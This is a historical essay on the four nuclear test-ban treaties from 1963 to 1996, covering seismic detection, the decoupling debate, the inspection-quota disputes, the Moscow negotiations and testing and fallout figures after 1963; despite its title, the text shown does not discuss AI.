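# From the Limited Test Ban to the Comprehensive Test Ban: did narrow limits on nuclear testing lead to wider ones, and what follows for AI?

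## What did the four test-ban treaties prohibit, and what did they leave out?

Between 1963 and 1996 governments negotiated four treaties that restrict nuclear test explosions. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 (LTBT, or Partial Test Ban Treaty) bans them in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 (TTBT) caps the size of American and Soviet underground weapon tests, and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 (PNET) applies the same cap to explosions for civilian work such as digging canals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions everywhere, but it has never entered into force. States have carried out more than 2,000 tests since July 1945 (United Nations, *International Day against Nuclear Tests*), nearly all of them before the CTBT opened for signature.

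### What a test is for

In a nuclear test, engineers set off a device and measure what happens. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a survey of the American debate from the mid-1980s, covers four uses of these tests: proving new designs, checking old ones, studying the effects of explosions, and making weapons safer in accidents.

New warhead designs need tests most. A warhead has to fit its missile in weight, volume and centre of gravity, and survive the acceleration of launch. Opponents of a test ban argued that any new design would need a trial explosion, even if it used familiar technology. More exotic ideas would have needed many explosions. One was a laser powered by a thermonuclear explosion, which would have fired X-rays at missiles thousands of kilometres away.

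Old designs need tests much less often than new ones, but supporters and opponents of a ban disagreed about how often. The warhead of the Polaris A1, an American missile, contained a mechanical safety device that began to jam after some years, which would have made the weapon explode with far less than its intended force. It was eventually replaced with a new design, which needed testing. In another case, a test showed that the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12 years, had weakened a warhead's first stage more than the designers had calculated. Opponents of a ban cited both cases as proof that an ageing arsenal needs test explosions. Supporters replied that stricter production standards and regular replacement of the part would have fixed the Polaris fault, that fresh tritium would have fixed the other, and that testing had only allowed a quicker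 or neater repair. They added that technicians can remove a weapon's active nuclear component, detonate the rest, and measure whether the conditions for a nuclear explosion were present.

Studies of effects examine what an explosion does to everything around it. In 1962 the United States set off a megaton-size device, Starfish, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It damaged satellites at great distances, on a scale nobody had expected.

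Supporters and opponents of a complete ban largely agreed that it would slow the improvement of nuclear forces and prevent some new developments altogether, and supporters wanted it for that reason. None of the four treaties requires a state to dismantle warheads, and a government that stops testing keeps every design it has already proved. It can even mount some of these warheads on new missiles, if designers fit the missile to the warhead. A test ban therefore restricts a government least when it has already finished the tests it wants.

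### Size, place and detection

The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases. One kiloton equals the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The TTBT permits tests of up to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, puts Castle Bravo, the largest American test, at 15,000 kilotons, and the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961 at about 50,000, more than 3,000 times Hiroshima. The National Academies' figure for the Soviet test is 57,000. Laboratories can also run nuclear experiments that release no more energy than a few pounds of ordinary explosive.

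How a nuclear explosion can be detected depends on where it takes place. An explosion in the air produces a flash that satellites can detect and infrasound, a very low-pitched sound that travels long distances. Wind also carries its radioactive debris across borders, where anyone with an air filter can collect it. Sound from an underwater explosion travels through the sea to hydrophones. Space has no air to carry sound or debris, so detection there depends on satellite instruments.

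Underground explosions are the hardest to monitor. If the rock holds, it traps the debris and hides the flash, so monitors have to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. A state that wants to cheat can weaken these waves by firing the device in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. American calculations from around 1959 suggested that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of 100 or more. Even a clear signal is not a direct measure of yield, because the same explosion shakes some kinds of rock harder than others.

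Detection has improved a great deal since then. The CTBT's International Monitoring System (IMS) combines seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radionuclide stations. In July 2026, 307 of its planned 337 facilities were operating, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation* (2026), from the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the network. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said in February 2026 that the system can detect test explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. His statement is in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), part of the NPT Briefing Book, a collection of documents for diplomats. A smaller explosion may still leave a trace, but the trace may not be enough to show what caused it.

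The LTBT bans testing in exactly the three environments that a state can watch from outside the tester's territory.

### Signature, ratification and moratorium

A government accepts a treaty's text by signing it and gives its final consent by ratifying it. An American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty; the Senate approved the LTBT by 80 to 19. A treaty binds its parties once it enters into force, and each treaty has its own condition for that. The LTBT needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, and was in force within ten weeks of signature. The CTBT needs ratification by the 44 states listed in its Annex 2, and enters into force 180 days after the last of them ratifies, according to the CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*. As of July 2026, nine of them had not ratified. The CTBT therefore has no legal force as a treaty,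 even though it has 179 ratifications, more than the LTBT ever had.

The TTBT and the PNET were not ratified until 1990, but signing them had already created a legal obligation. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a study from the intervening years, explains that both governments had to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaties' purpose, because neither had announced that it would not ratify them. Both had also declared that they would respect the yield limit.

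A moratorium is weaker still, because a government declares this kind of halt to testing without any treaty obligation and can end it when it likes. President Eisenhower announced one in 1958 on condition that the Soviet Union also stopped testing. He let the formal pledge lapse at the end of 1959, though neither side immediately resumed testing. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it did so the next day. It carried out 30 tests in the atmosphere within 60 days.

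Much of the restraint on nuclear testing still depends on voluntary moratoria. In October 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly urged states to maintain theirs, but stressed that such pledges lack the "permanent and legally binding effect" of a treaty in force (resolution reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book). Russia's moratorium is openly conditional. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, called for strict observance of voluntary moratoria, but added that Russia would have to take proportionate countermeasures if the United States or anyone else tested.

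### The terms of the four treaties

| | LTBT | TTBT | PNET | CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 5 August 1963 | 3 July 1974 | 28 May 1976 | Open since 24 September 1996 |
| Entry into force | 10 October 1963 | 11 December 1990 | 11 December 1990 | Not in force |
| Parties | More than 120 states, but not France or China | United States and Soviet Union (now Russia) | United States and Soviet Union (now Russia) | 188 signatories, 179 ratifications (July 2026) |
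| What it bans | All nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water; underground explosions whose debris crosses the state's borders | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Outside weapon test sites: single explosions above 150 kilotons and groups above 1,500 kilotons in total | All nuclear explosions, in every environment and for any purpose |
| What stays legal | Underground explosions of any size, if the debris stays inside the state's borders | Underground weapon tests up to 150 kilotons | Civilian explosions up to 150 kilotons each, and groups up to 1,500 if the other side can measure each one | Keeping existing weapons; research that involves no nuclear explosion |
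| How states check | Their own satellites, seismometers and other sensors ("national technical means") | National technical means; data on test sites and past yields; further measures agreed before 1990 | National technical means; advance information; foreign observers at large group explosions | The IMS, a data centre and consultations; on-site inspections only after entry into force |

In the three environments it covers, the LTBT bans weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion", as quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, so a government cannot evade the ban by calling an explosion peaceful. The treaty allows underground tests on one condition. According to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, a glossary entry from an American non-profit organisation, no radioactive debris may turn up outside the testing state's territory. The treaty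 does not limit the size or number of underground tests.

The TTBT limited the size of nuclear tests by two countries and has no provision for others to join. PNND's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* summarises the treaty's only undertaking on the number of tests as keeping underground tests "to a minimum", and the negotiators set no figure for this.

The TTBT also applied only to weapon tests, which was a serious gap. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* says there is no essential distinction between the technology of a nuclear device used as a weapon and one used to move earth. Either side could therefore have tested a large warhead and called it excavation. The Ford administration held the TTBT back from the Senate until the second treaty, the PNET, was ready. A White House paper in the Ford Library Museum's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explains that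 the TTBT "would have been incomplete" without it. The PNET closed the gap by extending the 150-kiloton cap to civilian explosions, but it also confirmed in writing that such explosions were lawful. Article III of the *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty* reserves each party's right to carry them out in another country at that country's request.

The three agreements of 1963 to 1976 still allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to test weapons underground at fixed sites, as often as they chose, with yields up to ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. France and China had signed none of the agreements.

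Article I of the CTBT removes the exemptions for depth, size and civilian purpose by forbidding every party to set off "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not define an explosion. The National Academies noted that negotiators had always postponed that question, including in the talks of the late 1970s, even though experiments with yields of a few tons or less can be of some use to weapon designers and are far too small for a monitoring network to detect. Research on fusion power raises the same problem, because one approach relies on a rapid series of tiny nuclear explosions.

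### From one treaty to the next

In date order, the four treaties appear to widen the ban step by step, covering three environments in 1963, large underground explosions in the 1970s and everything else in 1996. Their texts support that reading. In Article I of the LTBT, reprinted by Salem Press, the parties say that the treaty is without prejudice to a later one banning all tests, which "they seek to achieve". The TTBT commits its two parties to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground weapon tests. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, as published in Latvia's official gazette, Latvijas Vēstnesis, recalls the 1963 aspiration in its preamble, and the central phrase of its Article I repeats the LTBT almost word for word.

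None of this establishes that one treaty led to the next. Diplomats can put a promise in a preamble because they don't intend to keep it soon, and drafters borrow wording from whatever precedent is available. The stepping-stone claim, that a narrow limit makes a wider one easier to reach, had opponents from early on. The National Academies judged that the LTBT reduced public pressure for a complete ban by ending American and Soviet tests in the open air, and that there was little serious effort to reach one for the next 14 years. People also disagreed about the 150-kiloton limit. Its supporters expected governments to lower it step by step to zero, while some advocates of a complete ban feared that a threshold would be hard to remove once it was in a treaty.

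The earlier treaties may also have made little difference, with each agreement coming when the politics of the time allowed it. The dates alone cannot show which of these accounts is right. To show that an earlier treaty helped, we would need evidence that later negotiators used something it produced, such as a method of measurement, a standing body or a precedent for inspection, that they would otherwise have lacked. Evidence that it delayed a wider ban would be that pressure faded or talks stopped because a partial agreement already existed.

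## Why did the 1963 treaty leave underground testing alone?

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958. When that effort failed, they settled for the LTBT, which banned tests in only three environments. They had disagreed over how often foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, and this is the usual explanation for the failure. But some of the people who pressed the inspection problem hardest did not want a complete ban on any terms.

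### Fallout and the first proposals

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 yielded nearly twice the 8 megatons that American engineers had expected. Radioactive dust fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. A few weeks later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, publicly called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. Eisenhower's National Security Council dismissed the idea as impractical.

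American support for a test ban rose from 20 percent in 1954 to 63 percent in 1957, as scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's bones. More than 9,000 scientists signed the chemist Linus Pauling's petition against testing. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American weapons, denied any harm to health while its own internal studies raised doubts.

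Eisenhower saw early that nuclear testing was hurting the United States diplomatically. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May 1954. But for several years each side attached conditions that the other was bound to refuse. The first Soviet test-ban proposal, in 1955, was part of a disarmament plan that would have closed all foreign military bases. The United States wanted a test ban to include a halt to the production of bomb material.

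The protests were mainly about fallout, and a well-contained underground test releases hardly any. In September 1957 the United States carried out its first contained underground test, in Nevada. From then on a government could, in principle, satisfy much of the public without giving up testing.

### The Geneva experts and the moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. The timing favoured the Soviets, who had just finished a series of tests while the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower responded by proposing that scientists first work out whether anyone could police a ban. His science advisers supported a ban, partly because they expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year.

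The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. The Americans wanted 650 monitoring stations, or control posts, and the Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110. The British brokered a compromise of 160 to 170 on land, plus ten ships. The experts calculated that this network would detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide whether a suspicious tremor warranted an inspection.

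Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to testing the day after they finished. All three powers rushed through a last round of tests, and talks on a treaty opened on 31 October. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that the moratorium that began that autumn lasted nearly three years, across two presidencies.

The treaty talks soon stalled over the questions the experts had left open. The Western governments wanted international staff at the posts and inspections decided by majority vote. The Soviet government wanted its own citizens at posts on its territory and, at first, a veto over every inspection.

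### Earthquakes and big holes

An underground explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the first movement at every seismometer should be a push away from the source. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. A clear pull at any station therefore points to an earthquake. With a weak event, fewer stations can pick out the first movement from the ground's constant background shaking. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes also become about ten times as common with each whole step down the magnitude scale, so a smaller test could be confused with many more of them.

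This problem seemed to get worse within weeks of the talks opening. Air Force analysts studied underground tests from October 1958 and concluded that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the experts had assumed. When the American delegation presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side called it a diversion and disputed the figures.

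The Soviet scientists were at least partly right. Burr and Montford's documents show that the Air Force had put the number of small Soviet earthquakes "too high by a significant factor". Even some Air Force scientists doubted the estimate, but the work was so secret that the error went uncorrected for several years. It had reached President Eisenhower by July 1959, when his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that policing tests down to half a kiloton would mean inspecting about 1,715 events a year.

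Kistiakowsky's briefing also covered decoupling, which means weakening an explosion's seismic signal by setting it off in a very large cavity. Edward Teller, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and opposed a ban, had asked the physicist Albert Latter to calculate the effect. A device packed tightly into rock crushes and melts the rock around it and permanently pushes the rock farther out, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls. The pressure on the walls depends roughly on the energy released divided by the cavity's volume. If that pressure stays low enough, the walls flex and spring back, and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves.

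Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the effect might be a factor of 200. A 100-kiloton test would then look like one of half a kiloton, which the Geneva network would almost certainly miss.

The difficulty with decoupling was the size of the hole. The Caltech physicist Robert Bacher, who led a review of the problem, estimated that a 10-kiloton test would need a volume of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere about 124 metres across, at a cost of 2 to 4 million dollars. By the same rule, a 100-kiloton test would need ten times the volume, or a sphere about 267 metres across. The cheating state would have to dig the hole deep underground and dispose of the rock without attracting attention. Bacher doubted that this was practical but reported that the theory had survived severe scrutiny. John McCloy, one of the government's outside advisers on disarmament, thought the construction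 problems "almost insurmountable", but Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, wrote in December 1959 that decoupling was "much easier than had been thought".

These judgments were based on calculations, and Latter called his findings tentative. Eisenhower still concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests" and began to lean towards a narrower agreement.

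### A ban measured in magnitude

John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had argued since January 1959 for banning tests in the atmosphere and leaving underground tests until later. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told him this was politically impossible, because the Soviet Union could walk out and blame Washington. By April Eisenhower was offering a similar ban, which Khrushchev rejected as a "dishonest deal".

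In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would have banned tests in the air, under water and in space as far out as instruments could detect them, along with underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. That magnitude corresponds to roughly 20 kilotons in ordinary conditions. The National Academies explain that the drafters set the limit by magnitude instead of yield to avoid having to account for differences between kinds of rock, and between solid rock and cavities. This also avoided the decoupling problem, because a large explosion muffled to below 4.75 would have been allowed and so would not have needed to be detected.

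The Soviet government accepted the threshold on condition that both sides also suspend smaller tests while their scientists worked together on detection. Eisenhower overruled the Pentagon and McCone and agreed to a shorter suspension. The leaders were to settle the remaining issues, the length of the suspension and the yearly number of inspections, at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. The summit and the joint research then collapsed.

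Macmillan, the British prime minister, later blamed the failure of the 1960 talks on the American "big hole" obsession and the number of inspections it led Washington to demand. He may have been right, but the two sides were still far apart. When the Soviet government finally named a figure, in July 1960, it offered three inspections a year, while the United States had asked for about 20.

### How the moratorium ended

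After Eisenhower's formal pledge not to test lapsed at the end of 1959, neither side had promised much more than to keep holding off. Kennedy took office in 1961 and revived the threshold proposal. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories pressed him to resume testing. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found no urgent need to do so, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, attacked its report. In late July Kennedy ordered preparations for tests "not earlier than 1962". Days later he told the National Security Council that the country "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about the reaction at the United Nations.

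Khrushchev, under similar pressure from his own military and in the middle of a crisis over Berlin, resumed testing first, in 1961. Within two weeks the United States was testing underground, and in April 1962 it resumed atmospheric testing. The four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

The moratorium had produced almost three years of restraint without inspections, but it also lost the complete ban some of its best advocates. The physicist Hans Bethe had led the 1958 study that helped persuade Eisenhower to consider a ban. After examining the new Soviet tests, a group under Bethe concluded that Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full capacity throughout the pause. In January 1962 he said publicly that a test ban was "no longer a desirable goal".

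### Why three, and why seven?

Macmillan proposed a fixed yearly quota of inspections in early 1959. Khrushchev liked the idea because it removed the need to vote on each visit. He wrote to Eisenhower that "no large number would be necessary", since the mere possibility of a visit would have a sobering effect.

The American figure of 20 inspections came from a formula for inspecting a fifth of the unidentified seismic events above magnitude 4.75. In 1961 the United States asked for 12 to 20, depending on the number of unidentified events. It lowered its request to eight to ten by the end of 1962 and to seven by early 1963, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer of three in late 1961, when it insisted that each state rely on its own instruments. It offered "two or three" in December 1962, reportedly because Khrushchev believed that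 Washington would accept.

Seismology partly explains why the United States asked for fewer inspections. Research under Project Vela, the American detection programme, showed that earlier estimates had exaggerated the problem of small Soviet earthquakes. But this cannot explain the choice of seven inspections. In August 1962 the United States had also proposed dropping the threshold altogether, so it was now asking for fewer inspections to police a ban that covered many more ambiguous events.

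A simple calculation shows why no measurement could have settled the number of inspections. Suppose the instruments flag 100 ambiguous events in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Their chance of catching at least one test is about 27 percent with three visits, about 53 percent with seven and about 90 percent with 20. If only one of the events is a secret test, the chances fall to 3, 7 and 20 percent. Seismologists could estimate the number of ambiguous events, but they could not say whether a 27 percent risk of exposure would deter the Soviet leadership, or what a secret test would be worth to it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on verification, likewise argues that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

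The assumption about inspectors was also optimistic. Harold Brown had reported from Geneva in 1959 that an inspection visit had only a "very small" chance of success.

Five inspections looked like the obvious compromise to some of those involved, but neither leader proposed it. According to the National Academies, both felt too weak at home. Kennedy had to contend with the military, the laboratories and influential members of Congress, and Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his influence with his colleagues by agreeing to three. Even agreement on five might not have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about the number of unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. Moscow offered three, and Washington asked for eight to ten. They had not agreed on how much ground an inspection team could cover or how it would work.

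### Were inspections the real obstacle?

Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* traces arguments about verifying a test ban from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. As Daley summarises her history, the ability to monitor a treaty does not settle what counts as "adequate" verification. Technical evidence sets limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Opponents of a ban could describe decoupling under the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treat any remaining chance of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters could stress how hard it would be to dig the hole in secret, and the consequences of being caught.

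There is little sign that better monitoring softened opposition in Washington, as it should have if inspections were the real obstacle. The Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that the United States could keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". More inspections could not meet that objection, because it was to stopping American tests. Teller, whose laboratory had small weapons it wanted to test, had been looking for a way to exempt underground tests in September 1958, before anyone had the new seismic data and before Latter had worked out the theory of the big hole.

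Soviet objections, too, were more about secrecy than seismology. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, describes a long-standing Soviet view that inspecting a country's military activities before it has begun to disarm amounts to espionage. Khrushchev gave a more specific reason in his memoirs, writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some grounds for this fear, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country.

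Disagreement over inspections also doesn't explain why the Soviet government turned down narrower offers. In September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an atmospheric ban that needed no inspections, and in August 1962 they proposed one that also covered tests under water and in space. The Soviet government refused both. By 1962 it had carried out two underground tests, while the United States had carried out 89, and many Soviet weapons officials believed a partial ban would favour the United States.

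Gallagher's reading therefore fits most of the record, but not officials such as Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary. Both wanted a ban and would have accepted imperfect monitoring. McNamara told colleagues that the risk to the United States was greater without a treaty than with one. For such officials the inspection quota was a practical problem, because they needed votes in the Senate, where conservative Republicans had demanded an ironclad system. Better instruments might have won over some of those senators but would not have won over the Joint Chiefs, whose testimony against a treaty would probably have defeated it.

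### From American University to Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev and renewed public pressure for an agreement. Kennedy also wanted one because he feared the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and China worried him most. That spring, at Macmillan's urging, he proposed sending a personal envoy to Moscow, and Khrushchev agreed.

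Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a commencement speech at American University. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and called for "a treaty to outlaw nuclear tests", which he said was "so near and yet so far". He also pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later studied this pledge as an experiment in reducing tension. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any American president since Roosevelt.

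On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections, saying that the West would use them for spying. In the same speech he accepted a ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, which he had refused for years. He did not ask for a moratorium on underground tests, which his government had earlier wanted alongside any partial agreement.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Kennedy's speech. Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before he heard it, though it may have made a concession easier to defend at home. He was also in an open quarrel with China, which was holding its own bitter talks with the Soviet leadership that same month. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, believed that Khrushchev wanted a treaty to isolate Beijing. In Washington, 34 senators had called in May for a partial ban without inspections. By July a partial treaty suited both governments for reasons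 that had little to do with seismology.

Harriman had instructions to seek the most comprehensive treaty he could get. At the first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. He said that trusting Western inspectors not to spy was like trusting a cat in a room to eat the mice and leave the bacon. The Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, whom Moscow would have needed for any serious discussion of underground tests, but nobody answered. Kimball and Boese report both episodes.

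The negotiators turned to the partial treaty and finished it in ten days. Harriman gave up a clause that would have allowed peaceful explosions in the atmosphere with unanimous consent. In exchange, the Soviet side accepted an explicit right to withdraw and a procedure for amending the treaty by a majority that included all three original parties. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but Harriman promised only to explore the idea. The treaty set up no control posts and gave no one a right of inspection, because each government would use its own instruments to monitor the others.

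Exempting underground tests removed the dispute over inspectors. It also met the American military's main objection by allowing it to go on testing. In return for its support, the military received safeguards that included a vigorous underground programme. Because the exemption dealt with both problems at once, the speed of the Moscow talks does not show which was the greater obstacle.

The three governments said in the preamble that they aimed for a complete ban and were determined to keep negotiating towards it. They also said they wanted "an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances" (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)*, 2016). The treaty's terms went a long way towards ending the contamination. But the preamble set no date, forum or procedure for the complete ban, which the negotiators in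 Moscow had hardly discussed.

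## What happened to nuclear testing after 1963?

The LTBT ended open-air testing by the three countries that negotiated it, but they kept testing underground at roughly their earlier pace. As fallout declined, the protest that had pushed their governments towards a ban declined too.

### Tests before and after the treaty

The table below adds up the yearly figures in SIPRI's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. "Open" tests took place in the air, in space or under water. The totals exclude the two bombs dropped on Japan. They go by calendar year, so the first period includes the underground tests of late 1963.

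| | 1945–63, open | 1945–63, underground | 1964–74, open | 1964–74, underground | 1975–92, open | 1975–92, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 411 | 0 | 272 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 195 | 0 | 299 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 8 | 0 | 141 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 459 | 141 | 61 | 619 | 8 | 744 |

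The American underground figures match the official list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015), which counts 815 such tests and another 24 held jointly with Britain in Nevada. On that list, every American test after June 1963 was underground.

Israel, another party to the LTBT, may have broken the treaty once, in 1979. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* leaves out that year's "Vela incident" because no government or international body has officially found that it was a nuclear test. But it cites strong evidence of an open-air explosion, probably by Israel with South African help.

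In 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee on arms control wrote that the rate of testing had "actually increased" since the treaty (reprinted in Muskie 1973). Whether they were right depends on the years compared. The three original parties averaged 45 tests a year from 1951 to 1963 and 55 a year from 1964 to 1974, but the earlier period includes 1959 and 1960, when all three observed a moratorium. Excluding those two years, they conducted 584 tests in the 11 years before the treaty and 610 in the 11 years after it. Testing peaked in 1962, and no later year came close to that total.

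The treaty changed Soviet practice more than American practice. The United States tested in occasional campaigns until September 1961, when it began testing year-round in Nevada. It carried out 57 underground tests in 1962, a number it never exceeded in any later year. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before the treaty. It did so nine times in 1964, 24 times in 1972 and 31 times in each of 1978 and 1979, though these figures include civilian explosions. Burr and Montford write that the LTBT helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. This fairly describes the Soviet programme, but American underground tests were already routine before the treaty.

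France and China, which stayed out of the treaty, went on testing in the air. France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980.

### How far fallout declined

A large explosion in the air lifts radioactive debris into the stratosphere, where winds spread it around the hemisphere before it falls, mostly over the following months or few years. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a survey by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation, puts the debris's average time in the atmosphere at a little over a year. Strontium-90 comes from fission, the splitting of atoms in the bomb. Tests larger than a megaton accounted for over 90 percent of the energy released by fission, so most of the strontium came from a small share of the tests. The years with the greatest total yield were 1962, 1961, 1958 and 1954.

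New fallout therefore dropped soon after the three powers stopped. The amount of strontium-90 on the ground took longer to decline, because strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years and debris from the big tests of 1961 and 1962 was still coming down. The worldwide deposit peaked between 1967 and 1972, and UNSCEAR calculated that it would shrink by nearly half by 2000. From 1968 to 1988, most of the new strontium in the northern hemisphere came from Chinese tests. In the southern hemisphere, French tests were the largest source until 1976, and Chinese tests were the largest after that.

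Radiation doses also fell sharply. Japan's Ministry of the Environment puts the average yearly dose from tritium, another product of the tests, at 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 and 0.01 in 1999. By around 2000, all fallout made up 0.2 percent of the average background dose in the United Kingdom, according to IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency.

The number of lives the treaty saved is harder to estimate. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 American government study, which tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The treaty's benefit depends instead on how many more open-air tests governments would have conducted without it, which nobody can know. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because Kennedy had conditionally pledged in June not to test in the atmosphere. But the previous informal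 pause had collapsed, and the two superpowers then set off 175 open-air tests in 1961 and 1962. If the treaty prevented even one more round like that, it avoided a great deal of fallout.

Underground testing still carried some hazard. The U.S. Department of Energy lists almost every Nevada test before the moratorium as having released radioactivity that was detected off-site. Among tests from September 1961 onwards, such releases are the exception. According to the United Nations, a test that leaks, or "vents", can send considerable debris into the air.

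### The price in Washington

Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support the LTBT in the Senate, or at least not oppose it. They had already rejected a wider agreement. In the *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), the Joint Chiefs recalled their finding of 22 June that a comprehensive ban would be incompatible with national security if it permitted no tests below the limits of detection and gave no adequate right of inspection.

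The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the limited treaty on 12 August, a week after it was signed in Moscow. The *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* gives their reasoning. They thought that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons, that the United States could not catch up without open tests, and that the Soviet Union could close the American lead in small weapons by testing underground. Secret Soviet tests in the banned environments worried them less, because the likely gains were small compared with the overall military balance. They thought the possible political gains offset these technical losses, since the treaty might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

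Their most serious reservation was that the treaty might create "a euphoria in the West" and weaken support for military spending. They asked for four safeguards, which were American policies and not terms of the treaty:

- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories able to attract and keep good scientists;
- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
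- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Senators wanted to be sure that Kennedy would carry out these safeguards. The Senate's two party leaders, the Democrat Mike Mansfield and the Republican Everett Dirksen, went to see him, and on 10 September he sent them a letter with "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". The Congressional Research Service's *Updated "Safeguards" and Net Assessments* (2009), a report for Congress, says that the letter was instrumental in winning over Dirksen, and that his support brought enough other senators' votes. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks after the letter. Kimball and Boese write that Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support by agreeing to continue weapons development and to give the laboratories more money.

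The laboratories learned a lot from underground testing, though in 1963 nobody was sure how much it could teach them. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, credited the tests since 1963 with much of the effectiveness of Poseidon and Minuteman III, two missiles that each carried several warheads. Without those tests, he said, the country's systems would have been at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Walske was defending the test programme, so he had reason to emphasise its results. But *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that favours arms control, also argues that testing mattered. It says a total ban in 1963 could have prevented the small warheads that made such missiles possible. It says the same of the hydrogen bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen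 bombs years before 1963.

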